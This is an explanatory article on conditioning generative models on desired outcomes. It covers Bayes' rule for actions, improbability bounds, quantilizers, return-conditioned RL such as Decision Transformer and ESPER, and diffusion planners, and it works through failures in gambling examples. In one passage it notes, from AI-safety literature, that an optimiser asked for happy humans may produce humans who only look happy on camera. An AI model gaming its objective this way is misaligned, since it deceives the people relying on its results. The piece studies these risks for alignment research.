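# Conditioning generative models on desired outcomes: how it differs from forecasting and what can go wrong

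## Forecasting a future and generating a path to a chosen one

In outcome-conditioned generation, the user states a result and a predictive model produces actions or events that could have led to it. Forecasting uses the same learned probabilities, but the user describes the present and the model continues from there.

A generative model produces new samples that resemble its training data. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use "predictive model" for a generative model that has a probability distribution over observations of the world. For a language model, these observations are text. The model has learned how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is given the text so far, and it writes by drawing tokens according to those probabilities.

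Conditioning restricts a distribution to the cases in which some statement holds and samples from those cases. In a throw of two dice, each face of the first die has a probability of one in six. Conditioning on a total of ten leaves only three possible throws: four and six, five and five, and six and four. The first die now shows four, five or six, each with probability one third. A prompt conditions a language model in the same way, by restricting its distribution to texts that begin with the prompt.

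The dice also show that a condition about the end of a process changes the probabilities for its beginning. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of someone who will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow: if that is so, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. Nothing travels back in time, and only the estimate of the past changes. (Strictly, the user can condition only on what the training data could record, which may differ from the facts.)

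### Three requests about one commute

For example, an office worker has to be at her desk by nine, and a model has learned from a long diary of her mornings. She takes the bus on 70% of them, cycles on 20% and takes a taxi on 10%. She arrives on time on 50% of the bus mornings, 80% of the cycling mornings and 90% of the taxi mornings.

| Request | In words | In symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
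| Forecast | Will she be on time tomorrow? | P(future given present) | 60% |
| What-if forecast | Will she be on time if she takes a taxi? | P(future given present and action) | 90% |
| Outcome-conditioned generation | She arrives on time tomorrow. How does she travel? | P(actions given present and outcome) | bus 58%, bicycle 27%, taxi 15% |

The forecast averages over her habits, giving 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.60. In the what-if forecast, the user specifies the action and the model predicts the result, while in the last request the user specifies the result and the model generates the action.

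The same network can forecast a future and generate a path to a chosen one. Carroll, Paradise and colleagues (2022), in *Uni[MASK]*, trained a network on records of an agent crossing a four-by-four grid with a key and a locked door. They hid random parts of each record and had the network fill them in. The trained network could predict where the agent would be several steps later or choose moves towards a goal square that the researchers named, depending only on which parts of the sequence they supplied. Current systems for robots work on a similar principle. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its family of world models, describes a single architecture that can serve as a forward dynamics model (from an action to the next state), an inverse dynamics model (from states to the action between them) or a controller. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise describes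 one joint model that covers both "action-conditioned world prediction" and "future-conditioned action prediction".

### Bayes' rule for actions

The answer in the last row of the table follows from the what-if forecasts and her habits. The probability that she takes a taxi and arrives on time is P(taxi) × P(on time given taxi). It is also P(on time) × P(taxi given on time). Setting the two equal and dividing gives Bayes' rule, here with the present left out of the notation because it is the same in every term:

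P(action given outcome) = P(action) × P(outcome given action) / P(outcome)

The denominator is the same for every action, so P(action given outcome) is proportional to P(action) × P(outcome given action). For the taxi this comes to 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.6, or 15%.

An action gains probability if it does better than her average morning and loses it if it does worse. The taxi's share grows by half and the bicycle's by a third, while the bus drops from 70% to 58%. The bus is still the most likely answer because she takes it so often, and the formula multiplies by the prior, which is the distribution before conditioning.

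A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected value, regardless of how often she has taken that action before. If only punctuality counts, it orders a taxi every morning, even if she had taken one on just one morning in a thousand. Conditioning on punctuality would in that case give the taxi a probability of less than two in a thousand. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes conditioning as sorting outcomes by likelihood instead of optimality, so that a request for a lot of paperclips yields someone who goes to a shop and buys a lot of paperclips. That seems right for quantities that shoppers do buy, but it is less clear for a quantity that no shopper has ever bought.

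How much conditioning on success changes the action probabilities depends on how much the actions' success rates differ. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes a choice between two gambling machines, one paying out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. A player who has been choosing at random and now conditions on winning will pick the better machine with probability 0.505. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, one hundredth of the gain from always playing the better machine. The office worker gains somewhat more. If she chooses her transport each morning with the conditioned probabilities, she is on time 0.583 × 0.5 + 0.267 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 64% of the time, compared with 60% before and 90% if she always took the most reliable option.

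All this assumes that P(outcome given action) in the records is also the probability of the outcome when the model chooses the action, which may not hold. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert trader who buys before prices rise and sells before they fall, using information that isn't in the data. A model trained on the trader's record learns, correctly, that profit follows every purchase and every sale. When the model buys or sells without that information, it makes a profit only half the time. The diary has the same problem if the office worker takes taxis only on mornings when the roads are clear.

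### Policies, trajectories and luck

Her habits amount to a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The policy that produced the data a model learned from is the behaviour policy. Where there are many steps, the record of one run through them, with its situations, actions and rewards, is a trajectory; a reward is a number that scores a step. The return is the total reward collected over a trajectory. (The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a more general version in which later rewards can count for less.)

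These terms extend the rule for actions to long sequences. Russo defines a success-conditioned policy as the behaviour policy's probability of each action in a situation, given that the trajectory ended in success. Developers approximate it by collecting trajectories, discarding the failures and training a model to imitate the rest. Language-model developers do this with answers that were correct or that people rated highly. The Decision Transformer, a model that generates actions to match a requested return, belongs to the same family of methods.

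The commute is a stochastic environment because the same action in the same situation can have different results. Text generation is not, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Conditioning on success selects for everything that contributed to it, including what Russo calls "lucky draws" from the environment. When the model generates mornings under the condition, the office worker is always at her desk by nine, and traffic happens to be light whenever she takes the bus. She can copy the choice of bus but can't control the traffic, which is why her on-time rate is 64% rather than the 100% in the generated mornings.

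### The improbability bound

Because conditioning keeps the prior, it limits how probable a bad event can become. The bad event and the outcome cannot occur together more often than the bad event occurs at all, so

P(bad event given outcome) = P(bad event and outcome) / P(outcome) ≤ P(bad event) / P(outcome)

Suppose her driver runs every red light on one morning in a million, and she reaches the office within ten minutes on one morning in a thousand. If a user asks for a journey of ten minutes or less, the probability that the driver runs every red light is at most 0.000001 / 0.001, or one in a thousand.

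Suppose one morning in a million involves a reckless drive. If the condition holds on a thousand of those mornings, the reckless one may be among them, so the chance of generating it is at most one in a thousand. If the user asks for a journey so fast that it happens on only ten of the million mornings, that ceiling rises to one in ten. If the requested journey is as rare as the reckless drive, the ceiling is one, which guarantees nothing. Asking to arrive by nine, which happens on 60% of mornings anyway, keeps the ceiling at one in 600,000.

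The true probability can be far below this bound, and equals it when the bad event always produces the outcome. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, james.lucassen and evhub (2022) work with this worst case. If a condition ordinarily has probability x, and some hidden cause would guarantee it, then observing the condition multiplies the odds of that cause by 1/x. Adam Jermyn pointed out in a comment on the post that if the cause produces the condition only with probability p, its odds are multiplied by p/x, which may be no increase at all. The post's advice is to aim for "the broadest possible sufficient condition". A user who cares only that the office worker is there by nine should not ask for 8.47 exactly. The extra detail may do no harm, but it makes the outcome less probable and so raises the bound.

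Jessica Taylor proved a bound of the same form for quantilizers, agents that sample from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the best action. Picking at random from the top tenth amounts to conditioning on an event of probability 0.1. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution for the top tenth, and at most 100 times for the top hundredth.

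This guarantee depends on the model's prior. If the prior already gives the bad event a substantial probability, dividing by P(outcome) raises the ceiling on that probability further. The guarantee also weakens over repeated requests, since a thousand separate requests, each with a ceiling of one in a thousand, together have no useful ceiling. Similarly, MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

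### When a predictor counts as a planner

A planner picks actions because of their predicted effect on a goal. According to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an agent would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking it, but the rock fails this test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

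We can apply this test to the office worker's model by adding roadworks that cut the taxi's chance of arriving on time from 90% to 20%. The taxi's share of the generated mornings then falls from 15% to about 4%, so the choice responds to the effects of the action, as a planner's would. But a maximiser would have her cycle every day, whereas the conditioned model still has her take the bus on most mornings, only because she usually does.

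Researchers have not settled on what to call generating a path to a chosen future. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found that people use "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) argues that the natural thing to infer is a whole policy, weighted by its expected return, rather than a trajectory with a success label. A policy's weight then depends on how it does on average across good and bad luck, which filtering for successful trajectories does not measure.

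A forecast leaves the choice of action to whoever reads it, and a single what-if forecast covers only an action that somebody thought to ask about. Outcome-conditioned generation proposes the actions itself, possibly ones that nobody would have considered. But a program that requests a what-if forecast for every available action and carries out the best one is a maximiser, with no prior to constrain its choice. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a program that picks whichever action the model predicts will lead to the most happy humans may end up with humans who only look happy on camera.

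It is an open question whether asking for a path to a chosen result turns a predictor into a planner, and whether asking for such a path is more dangerous than asking for a forecast. The formulas do not resolve either question. The answers depend on how much of the outcome is luck, how rare the requested result is, and what the prior contains, all of which vary by case.

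## A gambling game in which conditioning on success fails

Conditioning on punctuality still helped the office worker, although it also selected for light traffic, which she could not reproduce. When failures bring large losses, selecting for luck in this way can produce a policy that loses on average, even though a safe action would have delivered the requested result every time. Researchers found this failure in methods that control an agent by telling it how much reward to collect.

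### Reward as an instruction

Most reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict how much reward will follow each action and to prefer the actions with the highest predictions. Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Schmidhuber (2019) described in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, instead gives the model a desired reward as input and has it output an action. For example, a user might command it to collect three points within ten steps.

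The training data don't have to come from an expert, because a trajectory that collected 3 points in ten steps is a correct example of how to collect 3 points in ten steps, even if the agent acted at random. A developer can therefore label any stretch of any trajectory with what it achieved and use it for training. Schmidhuber calculates that one run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples.

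Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built a working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. In a small problem, the program can estimate the probability of an action just by counting. It finds the recorded stretches that begin in the current situation, last the desired number of steps and collect the desired reward, then calculates the share of them that began with that action. This share is again an estimate of P(action given outcome).

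The toy example has two possible first moves. One gives 2 points and leads to a second step that loses 1, while the other gives 1 point and ends the run. The program chooses the 1-point move when asked for 1 point in one step, and the 2-point move when asked for 1 point in two steps. Nothing in this example is random, so the program can carry out both commands exactly. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the counting and can respond to commands that match no record.

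The Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced, applies the idea with the architecture used for language models. It learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. The developer writes each trajectory as a sequence of tokens:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

Here, s is a situation, a is an action, and R̂ is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from the current step to the end of the trajectory. If a trajectory earned rewards of 0, 2 and 1, its returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 1. Past rewards would make a poor instruction because the user wants to specify future rewards.

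During training, the network reads the tokens up to a situation and predicts the action that came next. For a choice between separate actions, the loss is

loss = −Σ log P(recorded action given the returns-to-go, situations and actions so far)

with the sum taken over steps. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to what the recorded agent did. For continuous actions such as the force on a joint, Chen and colleagues use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. Either way, the loss compares actions with actions. It never compares the return that a user requests with the return that the agent then gets.

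At run time, the user supplies a target return and the starting situation. The network generates an action, the environment produces a reward and a new situation, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. If the target was 3 and the first action earned 2, the next return-to-go token is 1. This repeats until the run ends. Upside-down reinforcement learning does the same and also counts down the remaining steps.

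This simple recipe did well on simulated walking and running. Across nine datasets, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100, Chen and colleagues report an average of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a conventional method that estimates the expected return of each action and lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. Results on four Atari games were more mixed. The Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout, where CQL scored 211.1, but only 15.4 on Qbert, where CQL scored 104.2. *RvS* (2021) groups such methods under the name "reinforcement learning via supervised learning" and covers versions that condition on a goal state as well as on reward.

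### Three actions, one of them safe

The walking simulations are deterministic, and the Atari games are nearly so. Paster, McIlraith and Ba argue in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that these benchmarks hid a basic fault in conditioning on success, and they designed a one-move game to expose it.

The player has three actions. The safe action always pays 1. The small gamble pays 1 half the time and −6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. The large gamble offers a bigger prize but loses 5 on average, for example by paying 5 half the time and −15 the other half. The behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time.

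A user now asks for a reward of 1. The large gamble never pays exactly 1, the small gamble does so with probability 1/2, and the safe action with probability 1. Overall, a reward of 1 turns up in 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2 of the trajectories. Bayes' rule then gives

P(small gamble given 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3

P(safe action given 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/2) = 2/3

A policy that imitates these trajectories therefore takes the small gamble a third of the time and earns an average of 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17. Playing the safe action every time would earn 1. More data won't help, because the policy earns −0.17 even when the model has learned every probability perfectly.

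Conditioning succeeds in making a reward of 1 more frequent. The data policy obtains it in half of its games, and the conditioned policy in five out of six. But in the remaining one out of six, the conditioned policy loses 6, which more than cancels the five wins. Its action probabilities don't depend on the size of that loss. If losing the small gamble gave a reward of −600 instead of −6, the conditioned policy would still take that gamble a third of the time, and its average reward would fall to about −99.

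Asking for more makes things worse:

| Request | Large gamble | Small gamble | Safe action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the data policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | −2.17 |
| Exactly 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| At least 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.38 |
| Exactly 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5 |

Only the large gamble ever pays 5, so a user who asks for 5 always gets the worst action, which earns far less than the data policy does by choosing at random. Asking for at least 1 is also worse than asking for exactly 1, because the large gamble can also return at least 1. Russo analyses such return thresholds in general. No trajectory matches a request for 10, so the formula divides zero by zero, and a trained network's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

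### Selecting the luck along with the action

In trajectories that ended with a reward of 1, the small gamble always wins. The losing games are still in the dataset, but under a different label. As Paster and colleagues point out, no policy could produce the selected trajectories in the real game, so it makes no sense to treat them as an expert's play.

If we hear that someone won 1 point in this game, we can correctly infer a one in three chance that they gambled. But that probability describes people who have already won, so it is a mistake for a new player to use it as a rule for playing.

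*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. One action gives a reward of 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Another always gives 10. Conditioning on 100, the highest return in the data, selects the first action, whose average reward is 1. A good policy should choose the action with the highest reward averaged over the random outcomes that follow.

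The inventors of upside-down reinforcement learning had recognized this problem. Srivastava and colleagues note that their way of choosing commands assumes the agent can repeat returns like those in its records, which does not hold in arbitrarily random environments. Schmidhuber warned that a model could be "misled by a few lucky past experiences".

Upside-down reinforcement learning has a partial remedy, because its agent can play again and retrain on the results. Suppose the agent keeps asking for a reward of 1 and trains only on its latest games. The odds that it takes the small gamble rather than the safe action halve each round, and are 1 to 2 after the first round, 1 to 4 after the second and 1 to 8 after the third. The average reward over those rounds rises from −0.17 to 0.30 and then 0.61, and it approaches 1 with more retraining. This works because the safe action always yields the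 requested reward. With a target of 5, the agent takes the large gamble in every game after the first round, and further retraining changes nothing. Yang and colleagues report that earlier papers have constructed cases in other random environments where repeated retraining diverges.

### Control as inference

Levine had described the same fault before either method appeared. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats choosing actions as a problem of conditioning. Each step has an extra yes-or-no variable that records whether the step was "optimal", and its probability of being "yes" is the exponential of the reward. (Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward keeps these probabilities below one and does not change the result.) Conditioning on "yes" at every step gives

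P(trajectory given optimal) ∝ P(trajectory) × exp(total reward)

This is a reasonable way to plan in a deterministic environment. If the starting situation is fixed and no action is favoured in advance, every possible trajectory starts out equally likely, so the one with the highest reward becomes the most probable.

In a stochastic environment, the conditioning also changes the probabilities of chance events. In the small gamble, a win has weight e¹, or 2.72, and a loss has weight e⁻⁶, or 0.0025. Given that the player took the small gamble and that the step was optimal, the probability of winning is 2.72 / 2.7225, or 99.9%, compared with 50% in the actual game.

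The value that this method assigns to an action follows from those altered odds. Instead of the average reward, it is the logarithm of the average exponential:

value = log E[exp(reward)]

The safe action has a value of 1, the small gamble 0.31 and the large gamble 4.31. The large gamble's value is highest because one good result dominates the average. With no prior preference among the actions, the conditioned policy takes the large gamble 95% of the time and loses about 4.7 per game. Levine calls this risk-seeking and explains that the method in effect lets the agent influence the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones.

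Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed and finding the policy that comes closest to the conditioned distribution while chance events keep their true probabilities. The average reward then replaces the logarithm of the average exponential, so the three values become 1, −2.5 and −5. The corrected policy plays safe 97% of the time and earns about 0.88 on average. It still gambles occasionally because its objective also rewards randomness in the choice of action. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number would remove most of this gambling.

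But the corrected method is no longer plain conditioning, because filtering recorded trajectories for good results gives the uncorrected distribution, with its improbable wins. To get the corrected policy, a program has to average over the possible results of each action, as conventional planners do.

### Which results a conditioned policy can deliver

Paster and colleagues prove when conditioning works exactly. They call a goal consistently achievable if a policy conditioned on the goal reaches it every time. Suppose the model has learned the data perfectly, its policy can use the whole history of the run, and the goal occurs at least sometimes in the data. Then the goal is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

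P(next situation given history) = P(next situation given history and goal reached)

where the history includes the actions so far. In other words, once we know what the agent has done, learning that it reached its goal must tell us nothing more about how chance events turned out. A reward of 1 fails this test, since hearing about the reward raises the probability that the small gamble won from 1/2 to 1. The goal "choose the safe action" passes it, and in a deterministic environment every goal does.

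An earlier draft of the theorem required independence only from the latest situation and action. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the published version uses the entire history. The theorem is still all-or-nothing, and almost any return in a game of chance will fail its test to some degree.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the damage when an environment is only slightly random. Their theorem has three conditions:

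- Near-determinism: at each step, the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε.
- Coverage: from every starting situation, the data policy obtains exactly the requested return with probability at least α.
- Consistency: the program reduces the target by each reward received, as the Decision Transformer does.

If a run has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

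For a run of ten steps with ε at one in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points for a return that occurs 10% of the time in the data. For a return that occurs 1% of the time, the bound is 10.2 points, which is more than the maximum score and so guarantees nothing. Dividing by α loosens the bound for rare returns, just as dividing by P(outcome) loosens the improbability bound for rare outcomes.

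Lowering the target does not always help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice that can be pictured as two slot machines. With ε at 1%, the good machine pays 1 point 99% of the time, but the data policy plays it on only 1% of turns. The bad machine pays 1 point 1% of the time, and the policy plays it on the other 99% of turns. Wins from the two machines are therefore equally common in the data, so a model conditioned on winning plays each machine half the time. It earns 0.5 on average, while always playing the good machine would earn 0.99. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting that would be worse. The prior does as much harm as luck here, because the data policy plays the bad machine often enough to cancel the evidence against it.

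If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is zero and so is the bound. A user who asks for the highest achievable return then gets an optimal policy, provided that the data contain that return, which they may not in a long task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with H steps in which moderate targets favour the wrong first action. The data policy reaches the higher targets in at most one run in 10^(H/2), which is one in ten billion for 20 steps. They also tested a simulated point moving on a plane, with a reward in the central goal region and a penalty in a ring around it. Random walks that reached the centre usually spent longer in the ring, so almost no trajectory had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned models never learned to get one.

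Conditioning on success can also fail when chance plays no part. Suppose that some recorded travellers reach a junction and always turn the wrong way there, while others start at the junction and turn the right way. A planner can combine the first group's route to the junction with the second group's route from it. Conditioning on whole trajectories cannot do this in general, because the data contain no successful journey from the first group's starting point. Researchers call this ability to combine routes trajectory stitching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists its absence as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Chen and colleagues had offered some evidence to the contrary, as their model could find shortest paths through a small graph after training only on random walks.

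Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods based on expected values beat return conditioning on most of the standard datasets they tried, especially mazes where an agent has to combine partial routes. The Decision Transformer did better on a pen-handling task with a small set of good data, 25 human demonstrations.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster's theorem suggests fixing the problem by conditioning on something that carries no information about luck. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, has three phases.

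It begins by sorting the trajectories into clusters. One network assigns each trajectory a label, and a second network tries to predict the next situation from the history and the label. Training is adversarial because it penalises the first network for labels that improve the second network's predictions. Without this penalty, a label could record which gambles won. Training also rewards labels that help predict the agent's actions, since the first network could otherwise avoid the penalty by putting every trajectory in a single cluster.

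ESPER then labels every trajectory with its cluster's average return and trains an ordinary conditioned policy on these averages instead of the actual returns. In the gambling game, the clusters correspond to the three actions, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. A small gamble that happened to win is now labeled −2.5, so the policy takes only the safe action when conditioned on a return of 1.

Paster and colleagues compared the best average reward of each method on three games of chance, all with a maximum of 1:

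| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The gambling score of −0.02 varied by 0.24 between training runs, so it is consistent with the calculated −0.17.

In Connect Four, players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent here plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a needed piece in the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a careful player, and half from one that only stacks pieces in that column. If the careful player always won and the stacker won only through the opponent's lapses, the stacker would account for one win in six. Imitating the winners would then score about 0.73 on average, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The paper's table lists 0.8 for return conditioning, but its text gives a ceiling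 of 0.2, or a 60% win rate. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24, so the true gap may be much larger than the table suggests.

2048 is a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random. The agent received a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. Return conditioning won around 60% of its games, whether it was trained on 5% of the dataset or all five million frames. ESPER could be set to win from 30% to 80% of its games.

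These results support the diagnosis, since only the methods that average over luck solved the gambling game. They are weaker evidence that ESPER is generally better than CQL. Paster and colleagues designed all three tasks, and the Connect Four and 2048 datasets each mix two very different players, which suits a method that sorts trajectories into clusters. The researchers acknowledge that adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and that the clustering may fail if the second network can't learn the environment well.

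Yang and colleagues object that two different ways of playing can have the same average return, so a policy conditioned on that average may blend them. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, instead conditions on a learned label for the whole future. Training requires the label to carry no information about each reward and next situation beyond what the history and latest action already provide (zero conditional mutual information). The label can therefore describe what the agent will do but not how lucky it will be. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policies achieve their predicted returns, and report much better results than the Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

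The user can't tell from a label of this kind which future is good. At run time, the program draws many labels that are likely given the data, estimates the expected return of each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. This resembles a quantilizer with the data as the trusted distribution, and drawing more labels brings it closer to a maximiser.

Schmidhuber had sketched a simpler version of this repair in 2019. He proposed using commands for expected rewards rather than actual ones in random environments. Where the next situation is also random, he proposed dynamic programming, which works backwards from later situations to earlier ones and averages over chance at each step. He acknowledged that this uses central parts of conventional reinforcement learning. Some robot controllers similarly condition on an action's advantage, which is how much better than usual the action is expected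 to do. All of these methods need something other than the conditioning to estimate an expected value, which makes the repaired system more of a planner than the original.

### Return conditioning in later work

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the Bayes' rule formula for several returns at once, so that a developer can set a target for each objective. As in the gambling game, this could go wrong when one of the objectives is safety. Records of fast journeys without an accident will include some reckless ones that happened to end well, and a model conditioned on speed and safety will imitate some of those too.

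A more recent test shows return conditioning doing well in a random environment. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a shop with 30 units of perishable stock and 20 periods in which to sell them. In each period the shop sets one of ten prices, and the number of buyers is random. Unsold stock costs $2 a unit. Each method learned from 500 recorded runs by a shopkeeper whose prices already suited the level of demand fairly well. The scores are percentages of what the optimal policy earns:

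| Method | Share of optimum |
|---|---|
| Return conditioning with a small network | 97.0% |
| Plain imitation | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| CQL | 92.6% |

Both return-conditioned methods beat CQL here, the reverse of the result in the gambling game. But plain imitation, which uses no target, did about as well, so nearly all of the score came from imitating the shopkeeper. Rawat writes that the Decision Transformer beat imitation, but this is inconsistent with the figures. Luck also matters less here because it is spread over 20 small chance events that partly cancel out, and no single sale can ruin a run.

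Rawat suggests that return conditioning finds the best policy if the environment is nearly deterministic or if the target return matches what that policy would earn. The gambling game is a counterexample to the claim that the second condition is sufficient. Its best policy earns exactly 1, but conditioning on a return of 1 still produces a policy that loses.

Rawat then made the recorded shopkeeper worse. When 90% of its choices were random prices, plain imitation, which had no target return, still reached at least 95% of the optimum and CQL stayed near 92%, while both return-conditioned methods fell to 86%. Rawat attributes the drop to the data containing too few runs near the target return to guide the model. Conditioning on a high return may also have selected for lucky runs, because a streak of eager buyers raises the return at almost any price, but the experiment does not separate the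 two causes.

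## Robot controllers that are told what result to reach

Conditioning on success suits a robot arm better than a gambling game, because the same motor command usually produces nearly the same movement. In the previous methods, a user requested a return and a network chose one action at a time. Diffusion planners instead generate an entire movement that ends in the requested result, and the robot then tries to carry out that movement.

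### Generating a whole trajectory at once

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to real examples, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new example, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time until a clean one remains.

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates trajectories. Diffuser treats a trajectory as a grid with one column per time step. Each column holds the robot's state (such as the positions and speeds of its joints) and its action at that step. The model denoises all the columns together because, when the final state is fixed, the first action depends on it as well as on the current state.

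Without steering, Diffuser generates movements like those in its data. To steer it, the program samples from

P(trajectory) × h(trajectory)

rescaled to sum to one, where h is large for trajectories that the user wants. There are two main ways to do this:

- **Fixing the end state.** Here h is zero for every trajectory that misses the goal. The program overwrites the last column with the goal after each denoising step and the network fills in the columns between, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph.
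- **Following a return estimate.** Here h is exp(total reward), as in Levine's method. A second network estimates the return of the half-denoised trajectory, and each denoising step shifts the trajectory in the direction that raises this estimate.

In both cases, the program also overwrites the first column with the robot's current state. Normally the robot carries out only the first action, and the program then plans again from the robot's new state.

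Janner and colleagues tested the first method in simulated mazes, where Diffuser made one plan at the start and followed it to the end. It averaged 119.5 on a scale where a reference controller scores 100. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which estimates expected returns like CQL, scored 47.0. When the goal changed every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while IQL fell to 16.9. The second method did less well against the alternatives, averaging 77.5 on simulated walking and running, about the same as CQL and slightly more than the Decision Transformer.

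Diffuser can also do some trajectory stitching. After training only on straight routes, it joined parts of two of them into a V-shaped one. But when Janner and colleagues used it only to forecast the results of actions that a conventional planner proposed, the combination did no better than random. Diffuser's success therefore seems to come from generating whole routes rather than from unusually accurate forecasts.

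### States first, actions afterwards

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which generates only the sequence of states because motor commands are often jerky and hard for a diffusion model to imitate. A separate inverse dynamics model then computes each action from two neighbouring states.

Decision Diffuser trains the same network to denoise trajectories with and without a label for their return, and it has no separate network to estimate returns. The labels are scaled from 0 to 1, and the program hides them a quarter of the time during training. At run time, the program sets the label to 1, the highest return.

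On the walking and running tasks, the program had an average score of 81.8, higher than Diffuser and CQL. The label can also describe a constraint, such as one block being above another, and the program can combine several constraints that never appeared together in training. In simulated block stacking, it satisfied such combinations in about 64% of attempts.

### Guidance weights

Having both versions of the network allows the program to exaggerate the difference between them. At each denoising step it uses

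guided noise = ε(x) + ω × [ε(x, y) − ε(x)]

where x is the half-denoised trajectory, y is the requested outcome, ε is the network's noise prediction with or without the request, and ω is the guidance weight. Up to a scale factor, the predicted noise is minus the gradient of the log probability, which is the direction in which a trajectory becomes less probable. The guided version therefore follows

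∇ log P(x) + ω × [∇ log P(x given y) − ∇ log P(x)]

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals ∇ log P(y given x), so the program approximately samples from

P(x) × P(y given x)^ω

A weight of 0 ignores the request, and a weight of 1 is exact conditioning. Ajay and colleagues used weights from 1.2 to 1.8. Applying the formula to the office worker's choice of transport shows what larger weights do:

| Weight | Bus | Bicycle | Taxi | On time |
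|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 15% | 64% |
| 2 | 46% | 33% | 21% | 68% |
| 5 | 15% | 45% | 40% | 80% |
| 20 | 0% | 16% | 84% | 88% |

A weight of 2 amounts to asking how she travels, given that the same choice would have got her there on time on two independent mornings. As the weight grows, the program behaves more like a maximiser, which would always order a taxi.

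For a weight ω of 1 or more, the improbability bound on a bad event becomes P(bad event) / P(outcome)^ω instead of P(bad event) / P(outcome). In the example of the ten-minute journey, raising the weight from 1 to 1.8 increases the maximum probability of a reckless drive from one in a thousand to about one in four.

If x determines whether the outcome occurs, P(y given x) is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) point this out for their own yes-or-no label in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, but they found that changing the weight still affected performance. Real guided networks evidently don't follow the formula exactly, so the bound is only a rough guide to their behaviour.

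### Plans that the robot cannot carry out

Both planners can generate a future that the robot cannot bring about. One reason is that steering also acts on the parts of a trajectory that chance decides, so it selects for luck. Leaving actions out of the generated trajectory does not prevent this. If the score goes from 0 to 1 in the generated states of the gambling game, an inverse dynamics model that has learned the records correctly still gives the small gamble a probability of one third.

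Plans can also be physically impossible. Suppose a robot never moves more than one metre per step, and a user sets a goal eight metres away in five steps. No trajectory satisfies this, so exact conditioning is undefined. But the program can still write the goal into the last column, and the network will fill in the others with steps that average at least 1.6 metres. The inverse dynamics model then outputs an action for each pair of states, even when no action could take the robot from one to the other. Ajay and colleagues warn that this model can be wrong about pairs of states unlike those in its data, and they report incoherent movements when the requested constraints contradict each other.

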